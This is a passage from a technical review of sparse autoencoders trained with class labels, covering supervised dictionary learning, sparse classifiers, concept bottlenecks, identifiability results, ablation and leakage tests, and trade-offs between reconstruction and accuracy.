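*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) fixes the length of the dictionary directions, which only stops the SAE from shrinking its latents and lengthening their directions to compensate. The directions never change in the table above, so this constraint alone would not stop the backbone from shrinking h. A stop-gradient on h in both SAE terms prevents those terms from pushing the backbone to shrink h, but it has the drawback described earlier.

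*SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to deal with this problem. It trained a tiny language model on Shakespeare together with SAEs before and after every block. The model's predictions did not pass through the SAEs, but the SAE losses updated its weights. To keep the activations from shrinking, the loss divided the reconstruction error by the length of the activation vector. If the error is squared, this only partly helps, because shrinking the activations tenfold still lowers the quotient tenfold. Dividing by the squared length would cancel the effect.

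New SAEs trained on the finished model generally gave better reconstructions at the same L0 than SAEs trained on an ordinary model. The finished model also had a slightly lower prediction loss. It had only four layers and overfitted its small dataset, so the SAE losses may have helped partly by limiting overfitting.

### Earlier work on dictionaries trained with labels

Training a sparse code for a classifier predates the SAEs used in interpretability research. In *Supervised Dictionary Learning* (2008), Mairal, Bach and colleagues learned a dictionary and a classifier together, combining a classification loss with the reconstruction error and an L1 penalty. Their inputs were image data rather than the activations of a deep network.

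*Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2012) separated these aims. For each input, an inner optimisation finds the sparse code that best reconstructs the input under a penalty. Outer training then adjusts the dictionary to minimise only the task loss. This requires the derivative of the optimal code with respect to the dictionary, which Mairal and colleagues showed how to compute from the code's nonzero entries. The code is still chosen to reconstruct the input, but training can settle on a dictionary that reconstructs less well if it classifies better.

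Label-consistent K-SVD, which Jiang, Lin and Davis introduced in 2011, assigned each dictionary direction to a class in advance. Its loss summed three squared errors: the reconstruction error, the error of a linear classifier, and the distance between a linear transformation of the code and an ideal code in which only the correct class's directions are active. The methods that assign latents to labelled concepts apply a similar idea to the activations of deep networks.

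Le, Patterson and White (2018) studied whether networks generalise better when they predict a label and reconstruct their input from the same hidden layer. They called these networks supervised autoencoders, also abbreviated SAE, but the hidden layer doesn't have to be sparse. They proved for the linear case that the reconstruction term makes the learned predictor more stable, and in their experiments adding the term never made predictions worse.

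*Embedding interpretable ℓ1-regression into neural networks for uncovering temporal structure* (2026) builds on the task-driven approach. It analyses recordings of cell activity with an autoencoder and a sparse regression that predicts how the autoencoder's code changes over time. Training the autoencoder first and fitting the regression afterwards gave the best reconstruction but the worst predictions. Passing gradients through the regression solver gave the best predictions. This shows the same conflict between reconstruction and the task, although the model isn't a classifier and the sparsity is in the regression rather than the code.

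### A sparse network for galaxy images

In *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, Wu (2025) built one of the simplest networks of this kind, the Sparse Feature Network. It is a ResNet-18 with a TopK operation between its final pooling layer and its linear output layer. For each image, TopK keeps only the four largest of the 512 pooled values. The network has no separate encoder, no decoder and no reconstruction term. Training starts from ImageNet weights and updates the network using only the prediction error, so the rescaling failure can't occur.

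The task is regression rather than classification. One network predicts the brightness of four spectral lines from images of about 250,000 galaxies. Another predicts metallicity, here the amount of oxygen relative to hydrogen in a galaxy's gas, for about 117,000. Metallicity varies by 0.207 dex, a logarithmic unit in which 0.1 is a factor of about 1.26. The second network predicts metallicity with an error of 0.087 dex using only its two most frequently active latents, compared with 0.085 dex for a dense convolutional network in an earlier study.

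Latent 61 responds to red, face-on galaxies with a bright core and raises the predicted metallicity. Latent 256 responds to blue, edge-on discs and lowers it. Latent 256 also picks up a bias in the data. The survey's spectrograph collects more light from a disc's metal-poor outskirts when the disc is edge-on, so the galaxy appears to contain less metal than it would from another angle. A person had to recognise this bias from the images and knowledge of the telescope.

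Sparsity reduced performance only slightly here, but this is little evidence that the same would hold for a classifier with many classes. The output for metallicity is a single number, so one latent proportional to the prediction would in principle be enough. The trained network comes close to this, with one latent for high values and one for low values, active on 99.6% and 87.9% of galaxies respectively. In the network for spectral lines, eight latents explain 99.99% of the variance, so most of the 512 seem to contribute almost nothing, as expected without a reconstruction term.

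Wu also used a linear classifier on four latents from the spectral-line network to separate galaxies with an active nucleus from those that are only forming stars. It reached an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.89 for a highly tuned dense network from another study.

### Accuracy against dense networks

Results vary more in larger networks. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP from scratch with a ReLU after its final projection and a much wider output of 55,296 latents. They first tried a reconstruction loss and TopK, but found that the ReLU and wider output were enough. The usual CLIP loss makes the codes of an image and its caption similar and those of mismatched pairs different. As with the contrastive losses in the previous section, this favours separate latents for mismatched pairs because the codes are non-negative. Only 0.66% of the latents end up active.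 The network classifies an image by comparing its code with the codes of the class names.

The extra width is essential, because in small trials ReLU without it reduced accuracy. ReLU also outperformed TopK and an L1 penalty, which made the codes sparse from the start of training. Qin and colleagues suggest that early sparsity limits what the network can learn, whereas ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually.

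*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) restricts the connections between latents and classes instead of using TopK. It trains a dense network, selects 50 of its final-layer outputs as latents, and assigns exactly five to each class by solving an optimisation problem. It then fine-tunes the network with these assignments fixed, so the backbone adapts to them. Each class score is the sum of that class's five latents.

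| Network | Test | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHiQPM, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 75.3% |
| CHiQPM, ResNet-50 | Bird species | 86.6% | 85.3% |
| CHiQPM, ResNet-50 | Car models | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| Sparse CLIP | ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Sparse CLIP | Average of six image tests | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| TopK language model | Easy science questions | 64.1% | 32.6% |

The fine-tuning matters a lot for CHiQPM. A sparse linear layer with about five inputs per class, fitted to the features of a dense network, reaches only 58.0% on ImageNet. Sparse CLIP does slightly better than its dense counterpart on average, but worse on ImageNet and at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues think Sparse CLIP's codes may focus too much on the main subject of an image.

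*CHiQPM* also shows how a classification loss can distort a latent. If two bird species share four of their five latents, raising a shared latent raises both scores equally and barely changes their relative probabilities. Nearly all of the gradient therefore goes to the latent that distinguishes them. In a small example with typical activations, that latent's gradient was about 4,000 times that of the shared latents. If the latent detects red eyes, this encourages it to fire on any other trait of the red-eyed species as well. Norrenbrock and colleagues add a loss that raises all five latents of the correct class and lowers the rest. On the bird dataset, this loss reduced the share of active latents from 39.9% to 22.3% without changing accuracy.

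The language model in the table loses much more accuracy. The models in *TopK Language Models* score close to chance on these multiple-choice questions, although the paper describes them as competitive with dense ones. The model in the table has 24 layers with 2,048 activations each, and all but the last two layers keep only 64 activations. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is 11.63, compared with 9.33 for a dense model of the same width. A dense model half as wide has nearly the same perplexity, 11.76, but answers 56.3% of the questions correctly. The sparsity increases gradually over the first fifth of training, so an abrupt start probably isn't the main cause. Applying TopK in 22 layers restricts the computation far more than one sparse layer before the output does.

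None of these networks combines all three losses described at the start of this section. Their results show that a classifier can predict well from a sparse final layer, but not how much accuracy it would lose if the same layer also had to reconstruct the activations.

### Bottlenecks with named concepts

A concept bottleneck model also makes its predictions through an interpretable layer, but each entry has a name before training. The network predicts concepts such as "red eye" and "long beak" from the image, and a simple classifier predicts the species from those concepts. The joint version trains both parts together with a concept loss and a classification loss. The layer doesn't have to be sparse, because the concept labels are supposed to give each entry its meaning.

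*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much annotation this can take. Its model, EA-CBM, updates the last block of the image encoder together with the concept layer and the classifier. Training uses concept labels for images and, where available, outlines of where each concept appears. The outlines are used because labels alone don't ensure that a prediction is based on the right part of the image. An older model, for example, correctly predicted that a lamp had a shade, but mainly from the stem. Outlining every image may be unnecessary, since accuracy stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the fully annotated version when only 5% of the images had concept labels and outlines.

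The list of concepts also limits the prediction. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has to locate a treasure but is given only two concepts, the distances to the North and South Poles. If the treasure may be underground, the model has no concept for depth, and two places with the same distances can need different answers. An extra path around the bottleneck would let the model use depth, but the concepts would then no longer explain the whole prediction. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares several concept bottlenecks with a standard model that has no bottleneck, and the standard model was the most accurate on every dataset.

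A sparse layer trained without concept labels can learn a latent for depth if depth helps the prediction, but someone then has to work out what the latent means. Named concepts avoid that work, although a concept's value may also carry other information about the class.

### What class labels can recover in theory

Class labels describe an image much less fully than concept labels do. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, class labels are still enough to recover the underlying factors of the data, such as the size or colour of an object. They assume that an unknown but invertible process turns the factors s into an input, that the true class probabilities are softmax(Ws) for some matrix W, and that training reaches the best possible classification loss on the whole data distribution.

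Let r be the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the class probabilities. This is the rank of W after subtracting the average of its rows, so it is at most the number of classes minus one. If h has at least r entries, the part of h that the linear head uses must be a linear function of the factors:

h_used = As, with UA = W

The backbone may be very complicated, but applying it after the process that created the input amounts to multiplying by a matrix. If h has fewer than r entries, the best solution is generally nonlinear and distorts the factors.

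A linear mixture can still combine several factors in each entry. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of extra conditions that make the factors separable. In one, each class generates its own distribution of factors, as when a person thinks of a digit and then writes it. The factors must be non-negative, independent within a class and exponentially distributed, and all classes must be equally common and have equal entropy. The activations must also be non-negative, with exactly as many entries as there are factors. Then, among the networks with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest activations has one entry for each factor.

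The other set applies when the factors determine the label, as when a person labels a photograph. It requires that at most k factors be active at once and that every set of 2k columns of the matrix that compresses the factors be linearly independent. The learned matrix A then has the same property, and only one combination of k or fewer factors fits a given activation.

Suppose there are three factors with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any two of them are linearly independent, so the condition holds for k = 1. If only one factor can be active, the activation (2, 2) must come from the third factor at strength 2. If two can be active, it could also come from the first two factors, each at strength 2, and we couldn't tell from h which factors were active.

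The number of classes therefore limits what can be learned from labels. Ten classes give at most nine independent combinations, and any ten columns with nine entries are linearly dependent. If there are more factors than combinations, 2k can be at most 9, so the theorem covers at most four active factors per image.

Recovery is also harder in practice than the theorem might suggest, because the theorem guarantees a unique answer only when A is known. In simulations, a sparse regression trained on the true factors recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning without access to the factors, which is closer to what an SAE does, reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one factor was active and did clearly worse when more were active.

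Neither result directly covers a TopK layer inside a classifier. The result for sparse factors concerns a dense layer that is decomposed afterwards, so it supports post-hoc SAEs at least as much as joint training. The result for non-negative activations is closer to a ReLU layer, but it holds only when the layer has exactly as many entries as factors, whereas Sparse CLIP works well because its layer is very wide. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, moderate departures from equal entropy and exponential distributions did little harm, but allowing negative factors substantially weakened the match between entries and factors.

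### Explaining a different network

When a head reads only the sparse code, an explanation in terms of active latents covers everything the head uses, because no reconstruction error carries other information to the prediction. The layers before the code are still as opaque as in any deep network.

But these latents belong to the new network. If a hospital wants to know why its existing classifier mistakes one disease for another, a sparse replacement with the same accuracy could make different mistakes, or make the same ones for different reasons. The galaxy networks show that similar accuracy doesn't imply a similar internal organisation. Wu predicted metallicity from the two strongest principal components of a dense network trained on the same target, with an error of 0.175 dex. Two latents of the sparse network gave an error of 0.086 dex, so the dense network evidently did not arrange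 the same information along two dominant directions.

Starting from the existing model may reduce the difference. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) take a trained SAE and fine-tune the language model around it with a small set of additional weights, so that the model works better with the SAE's reconstructions. This keeps most of the original model, but the result is still a different model. To use its latents to explain the original, one would have to check that the two models make the same predictions on individual inputs, including the same errors, and respond the same way when the inputs change.

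Someone building a classifier from scratch can avoid this problem by deploying the sparse network itself. If an existing classifier must stay unchanged, its backbone has to remain frozen.

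## Whether a class latent describes the classifier or the label

With a frozen backbone, the latents come from the classifier being studied, but they may still fail to explain its decisions. An activation usually holds more information than the later layers use, and a label-based loss favours any information that predicts the label. A class latent built on information the classifier ignores would identify the class well without explaining the prediction.

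### Horns and grass

Suppose a classifier labels photographs as "cow" or "horse", and its activation h has two entries. The first is 1 if the photograph shows grass, and the second is 1 if it shows horns. The remaining layers predict "cow" if the first entry is above 0.5 and don't use the second.

| Photographs | Number | h (grass, horns) | True class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 80 | (1, 1) | Cow | Cow |
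| Cow on a beach | 20 | (0, 1) | Cow | Horse |
| Horse on grass | 20 | (1, 0) | Horse | Cow |
| Horse on a beach | 80 | (0, 0) | Horse | Horse |

A classifier that predicts "cow" from grass is right on 160 of 200 photographs, while horns match the true label on all 200. A "cow" latent trained on the true labels therefore does best by tracking horns, whereas one trained on the classifier's predictions does best by tracking grass. The two latents behave identically on the 160 photographs that the classifier gets right. When the classifier mistakes a horse on grass for a cow, the grass latent activates and points to the cause of the mistake, but the horn latent doesn't activate. Someone who saw only the horn latent would probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier recognises cows by their horns.

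Predicted labels help only if the data contain such mistakes. Without the 40 misclassified photographs, grass and horns would always occur together, and a latent that tracked grass, horns or any mixture of the two would fit both sets of labels perfectly. This could easily happen on the classifier's own training data, where the classifier may make almost no errors. Training on the classifier's probabilities instead of its top class would give more information, since the probabilities vary even among correct predictions.

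Le Bail and colleagues train ClassifSAE on the language model's own predictions. Stępień and colleagues use ImageNet's true labels with CLIP embeddings, so their latents describe what the embeddings contain about each class rather than how a particular classifier decides.

### Information that a network holds without using

Networks hold information they don't use. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task didn't require.

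In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count the black shapes in an image, from one to ten, which it did with 100% accuracy. They trained linear probes to read the count from the activation vector of a single image patch. To test whether the network used that vector, they copied it from one image's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed.

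In the final layers, probes on patches containing a shape predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches had no effect on the classifier's prediction. A class latent trained there could therefore track the count almost perfectly without describing anything the classifier uses. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches predicted the count only weakly, yet copying one patch could change the classifier's prediction from 1 to 2. A search for latents that predict the class could therefore miss activations that affect the prediction. These results come from one small network with artificial images, though the pattern held for the 20 image pairs tested.

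A language-model experiment shows a similar gap among SAE latents. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the latents of a published SAE first by the alignment between each latent's dictionary direction and the probe's weights, then by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

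Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed it for 6%, and removing random latents changed it for 1%. The shared latents were bound to have some advantage, because the gradient had helped select them. It is more informative that the probe-only latents moved the probe's own output almost five times as much as the shared ones did. On statements held out from the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the probe-only latents did have some effect on the answer.

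### What ablation can settle

A latent can be useful even if it represents information the classifier doesn't use. If h encodes horns, one could probably repair the cow classifier by retraining only its last layer on photographs with more varied backgrounds. An ablation can help determine whether the current classifier uses the latent.

Yang and colleagues accept part of the objection, writing that the one-to-one match between relations and latents in AlignSAE comes from the training objective and need not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. They also say that one can check whether the model is using a relation by seeing whether that relation's latent activates. This doesn't follow, because an active latent shows only that the relation is readable from h. Their evidence that the model uses a relation comes from the swap tests. In their two-relation task, a linear probe identified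 the relations almost perfectly, but adding the probe's direction to the activation changed the answers less often than adding AlignSAE's did.

If the layers after h are linear, the effect of an ablation is easy to calculate. Let w be the weights for "cow" minus the weights for "horse". Removing a latent with value z and dictionary direction d lowers the lead of "cow" by

z · (w · d)

In the example, w is proportional to (1, 0). Removing a horn latent with direction (0, 1) has no effect, while removing a grass latent with direction (1, 0) changes the prediction from "cow" to "horse".

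However, a latent's dictionary direction may not match what the latent detects, because the class loss trains the encoder while the direction comes mainly from the reconstruction error. Suppose activations have two coordinates, grass and horns, and the SAE has a latent for horns but none for grass. It minimizes the reconstruction error by outputting the average activation for inputs with horns, (0.8, 1), and for inputs without them, (0.2, 0). The horn latent's direction is the difference, (0.6, 1), which includes grass because most cows in the data stand on it.

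Removing this latent from a cow on grass moves h from (1, 1) to (0.4, 0), and the prediction switches to "horse". The same happens for all 80 cows on grass, although the classifier ignores horns. The ablation shows that the classifier uses the latent's direction, but not that it uses horns. The conditional flip rate has the same limitation. A free latent for grass would solve the problem here, because the horn latent's direction could then be (0, 1). Another test is to paint out the horns in the photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

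### Leakage

Another problem with named latents is leakage, where a latent also carries information that its name doesn't cover. For example, a latent assigned to "horns" might be slightly more active when grass is present. The concept can also leak into the free latents, as it did in AlignSAE without the decorrelation loss. The best measurements of leakage come from the concept bottlenecks described in the previous section.

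Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, I, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let c be a concept's true label, ĉ its learned value, y the class and H(y) the uncertainty about the class. Their main score is

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Suppose the class is positive whenever at least one of two concepts is present, and each concept is independently present in half of the inputs. Knowing the first concept's true label removes 38% of the uncertainty about the class. Now suppose the first concept's learned value is 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.4 when only the second is present, and 0.1 when neither is. A cutoff of 0.5 identifies the first concept perfectly. But the exact value also determines the class, removing 100% of the uncertainty,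 so the leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues trained pairs of bottlenecks with nearly equal accuracy but different amounts of leakage. All used joint training, with a weight λ on the concept loss. They replaced every learned value with the true label to see how much the classifier relied on leaked information. The last column shows how far accuracy then fell below that of a classifier trained on the true labels.

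| Dataset | Concept values | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Artificial table | Unbounded scores, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Flat shapes | Unbounded scores, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Flat shapes | Unbounded scores, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
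| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

In the last pair, both models predict the concepts and the class perfectly, yet one fails on most inputs when given the correct concepts. Concept accuracy alone can't reveal this failure. A larger λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and helped less when the concept values were unbounded.

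Most SAE latents have no upper bound, so their activations can carry a lot of extra information. AlignSAE's value loss even encourages this leakage, since it trains a relation's latent to carry information about the answer. With a frozen backbone, leakage can't affect the original predictions, but it can still mislead someone who interprets a latent by its name.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. One model tested in the paper classifies birds using 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled units. It was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck designed to prevent leakage, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

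This worked only with an extra loss that trains the classifier to predict the class from the true concept values together with the unlabelled units. With this loss, the five largest weights for each class included an average of 4.3 of the five that the leak-free model relied on most, compared with 2.0 without it. The 500 unlabelled units resemble an SAE's free latents, so the result suggests that class information in free latents does little harm if each named concept stays in its own latent. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues would still object that a person can't fully follow a prediction that depends on 500 unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions.

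### When labelled concepts conflict with the representation

A missing concept can also distort the labelled concepts. *Concept frustration* (Parisini et al.), the source of the treasure example in the previous section, looks for such distortions by comparing labelled concepts with the dictionary of an SAE trained without labels. The comparison weights each direction by how strongly it affects the output of a small classifier, so directions that don't affect the class get zero weight.

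Two labelled concepts conflict with a latent if the sign of their similarity to each other differs from the sign of the product of their similarities to the latent. Suppose positive and negative sentiment have a similarity of −0.5, but their similarities to a latent for emotional intensity are 0.6 and 0.7. The two concepts seem to be opposites, yet both are similar to the latent. The strength of the conflict is the product of their similarities to the latent, 0.42.

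In 600 simulated datasets, a concept bottleneck predicted both the class and the labelled concepts less accurately when a hidden concept conflicted with the labelled ones. A network without a bottleneck did about as well when the hidden concept conflicted with the labelled ones as when it reinforced them. In two real tasks, detecting sarcastic headlines and telling gulls from terns, Parisini and colleagues labelled the missing concept and retrained the bottleneck. The conflict between the original two concepts fell in both tasks, though an unweighted comparison showed no change. The evidence is weak (p = 0.049 in each task), but it suggests that a label-free SAE could be useful even when labels are available, because a labelled concept that fits the representation poorly may mean the list of concepts is incomplete.

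### SAEs with random parts

High scores don't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept part of their random starting weights. One version froze the encoder and another froze the decoder. A third, called soft-frozen, let each dictionary direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

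The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 active latents. The probing score is the accuracy of a sparse probe with one or five latents. The editing score measures whether changing selected latents alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others intact.

| SAE | FVE | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
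|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Across three layers in two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither does well on both tests.

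The soft-frozen directions are also not entirely random, because training can still move them toward a concept. If r is the starting direction and f is a perpendicular concept direction, then 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the concept. However, raising the limit to 0.95, which leaves much less room for learning, only lowered the editing score to 0.681.

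Korznikov and colleagues are still right about the narrower point that a good score on these tests doesn't show that the SAE has found the network's own concepts. In a dictionary of over 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance. The researchers also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of these directions, despite an FVE of about 0.71.

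All of these SAEs were trained without labels. The comparison matters more with a class loss, because the loss acts on the encoder. A class-conditioned SAE with a random, frozen decoder could probably still learn latents that predict the class, so we would learn little about the dictionary from their accuracy.

### Edits that produce abnormal activations

An edit may also change the output simply because it produces activations that don't normally occur in the network. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in SAEmnesia (which some of the same researchers had helped develop), SAeUron and an adapted G-SAE. At a typical strength, removing an object put 28% of activation values outside their original distribution for SAEmnesia, 27.6% for SAeUron and 18.8% for G-SAE.

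But the latents were good at locating objects, so Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues used them only to mark the patches containing the object and their immediate neighbours. They then replaced those patches' activations with activations from elsewhere in the same image. The removal score below is the average used earlier for SAEmnesia. An image model judged whether each picture contained visible artefacts, such as grey blobs.

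| SAE | Artefacts, direct edit | Artefacts, replacement | Removal score, direct edit | Removal score, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 89.9 | 95.3 |

Only 2% of unedited images had artefacts. In a smaller comparison, 18 people found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images and 10.0% of those made with replacement, so the automatic judge probably understated the difference. But when SAeUron was used to remove dogs, replacement lowered the artefact rate only from 56.9% to 52.9%.

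The standard removal score missed most of this damage because it only checks which objects and styles a classifier recognises. Damage could also go unnoticed when someone edits a classifier's activations, because a classifier always returns a class, however abnormal its input. Setting a latent to zero is usually a milder change than multiplying it by a large negative number, but it can still produce unusual combinations of latents. Tiwari and colleagues checked for this by measuring the size of their edit, which removed 5.7% of the activation's length on average, and by confirming that the model still answered "True" or "False". Copying activations from a real input, as Huang and Chang did, keeps each copied vector realistic, but its combination with the rest of the image may be unrealistic.

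### Controls for a sound study

Each of the following controls rules out a different explanation for an apparently good class latent.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Training on shuffled labels | The method would find associations with any labels, even meaningless ones |
| A linear probe on h | The SAE gets credit for class information that is already easy to read from h |
| A label-free SAE with the same L0 | The improvement comes from the sparse code itself, not from the labels |
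| Held-out data | The latents have memorised the training examples |
| Ablation inside the original classifier | The latents carry information that the classifier ignores |
| Several random seeds | The result is an accident of one training run |

Researchers should test an SAE trained with shuffled labels on held-out data, because a large enough SAE might memorise the labels. ClasSAE passed this test, as almost none of the associations it learned from shuffled labels held on new images. The label-free SAE should have the same number of latents as the class-conditioned one, and researchers should use labels to pick its best latents after training. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the effect of training with labels from the effect of using them to select latents. The frozen baselines would show how much of the score a partly random dictionary can reach.

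The held-out data should include enough misclassified inputs to report results on them separately, since a latent for the true class and one for the predicted class differ on these inputs. The ablation should leave the reconstruction error in place, and its effect should be compared with that of removing random latents that change the activation by a similar amount.

The horn latent would pass the tests with shuffled labels, held-out data and several seeds, because horns do predict the true class. Ablation would reveal that the classifier doesn't use horns, but only if the latent's direction had no grass component. Painting the horns out of the photograph would reveal this either way, because the classifier would still predict "cow".

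## How interpretability, reconstruction and accuracy trade off

Adding a class loss usually makes an SAE's reconstructions worse. It may also lower accuracy, depending on which of four quantities a paper means by "accuracy."

### Four meanings of accuracy

| Accuracy | What makes the prediction | What the prediction has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | The original classifier, from h | The true label |
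| Recovery accuracy | The original classifier's later layers, from ĥ | The original prediction |
| Head accuracy | A classifier that takes the code z as input | The true label or the original prediction |
| Retrained accuracy | A new network trained through its own sparse layer | The true label |

With a frozen backbone, as before, the classifier can lose accuracy only if someone passes ĥ to its later layers in place of h.

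Recovery accuracy limits how much it can lose. If the original classifier has accuracy a, and a share r of its predictions stay the same after the replacement, the new accuracy lies between

a − (1 − r) and a + (1 − r)

With a = 80% and r = 95%, accuracy after the replacement can range from 75% to 85%. It could stay at exactly 80% while 5% of the predictions change, if the replacement corrects as many errors as it introduces. Those changes are fine for someone who only wants correct answers, but they are a fault when the aim is to explain the original classifier, because its mistakes also need explaining.

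Head accuracy measures how much class information one classifier, the head, can extract from the code. It can be high even when recovery is low, because the head doesn't use the decoder. Retrained accuracy is the accuracy of a different network. Among the sparse networks in the earlier section, it ranged from slightly above the dense network's accuracy to far below it.

### Why the aims compete

Suppose activations vary in three perpendicular directions, and each needs one active latent. The background of the photograph accounts for 8 units of variance, the lighting for 1.5 and the class for 0.5. The classifier uses only the class direction.

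| Active latents | L0 | FVE | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and lighting | 2 | 0.95 | No |
| Background and class | 2 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Class only | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| All three | 3 | 1.00 | Yes |

If only two latents can be active, the ones for background and lighting reduce reconstruction error the most. A class loss strong enough to bring in the class latent lowers FVE by 0.10, because that latent replaces the one for lighting. With three active latents, the class latent no longer has to replace another. How much a class loss lowers FVE therefore depends on L0, and a drop measured at one L0 may not hold at another.

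In real activations, differences between classes often make up a good part of the variance, so an SAE trained without labels encodes many of them anyway. A class loss can also make the SAE represent the same thing twice, as with the separate fur latents for cats and dogs in the section on contrastive losses. Such duplicates take up room in the dictionary as well as among the active latents.

### When lost variance does no harm

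In the third row of the table, the SAE loses 95% of the variance and every prediction survives. If the layers after h are linear, we can say exactly when this happens. Let e = h − ĥ be the reconstruction error, a the predicted class, b any other class, and m the lead of a over b. Replacing h with ĥ changes the lead to

m − (w_a − w_b) · e

where w_a and w_b are the two classes' weights. The prediction changes only if this becomes negative for some b. An error perpendicular to all the differences between class weights has no effect at all, however large it is.

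With N classes, the differences between a linear classifier's weight vectors span at most N − 1 directions. If the classifier has four classes and 2,048 activations, errors in at least 2,045 directions therefore have no effect on its decisions. This helps explain how ClassifSAE could recover about 96% of Llama's decisions from 20 latents. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CLIP's embeddings have 768 entries, so errors in any direction may affect the class scores. Small errors still don't change the decision when the top class's score is far ahead of the others.

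Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both quantities on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs. They trained SAEs without labels on another image collection. They then trained a linear probe on the original ImageNet embeddings and counted how often its prediction stayed the same when reconstructed embeddings replaced the originals. Their Matryoshka SAE sums the reconstruction errors at several values of k, and one version gives more weight to the errors at small k.

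| SAE | Variance lost | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on small k | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.003 | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 0.2% | 99.5% |

The TopK SAE with k = 64 loses about 16 times as much variance as the one with k = 256, but changes only about five times as many predictions. The first Matryoshka SAE reconstructs better than TopK with k = 256, but preserves no more predictions. So FVE is only a rough guide to recovery accuracy, even among SAEs trained without labels to indicate which variance matters. A class-conditioned SAE could in principle have a low FVE and change almost no predictions.

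### What the class loss cost ClasSAE

Stępień and colleagues compared ClasSAE with label-free SAEs on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet, with a target L0 of 380. The accuracy below is a kind of head accuracy, measured without training a separate head. ClasSAE predicts the class with the highest score s_c, and the label-free SAEs apply the same rule using a PMI table. All figures are averages over five training runs.

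| SAE | L0 | FVE | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 383 | 0.986 | 67.8% |
| BatchTopK | 381 | 0.973 | 0.2% |
| TopK | 380 | 0.970 | 61.1% |
| Matryoshka | 381 | 0.968 | 0.2% |
| L1 penalty | 346 | 0.899 | 76.0% |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 381 | 0.977 | 0.1% |
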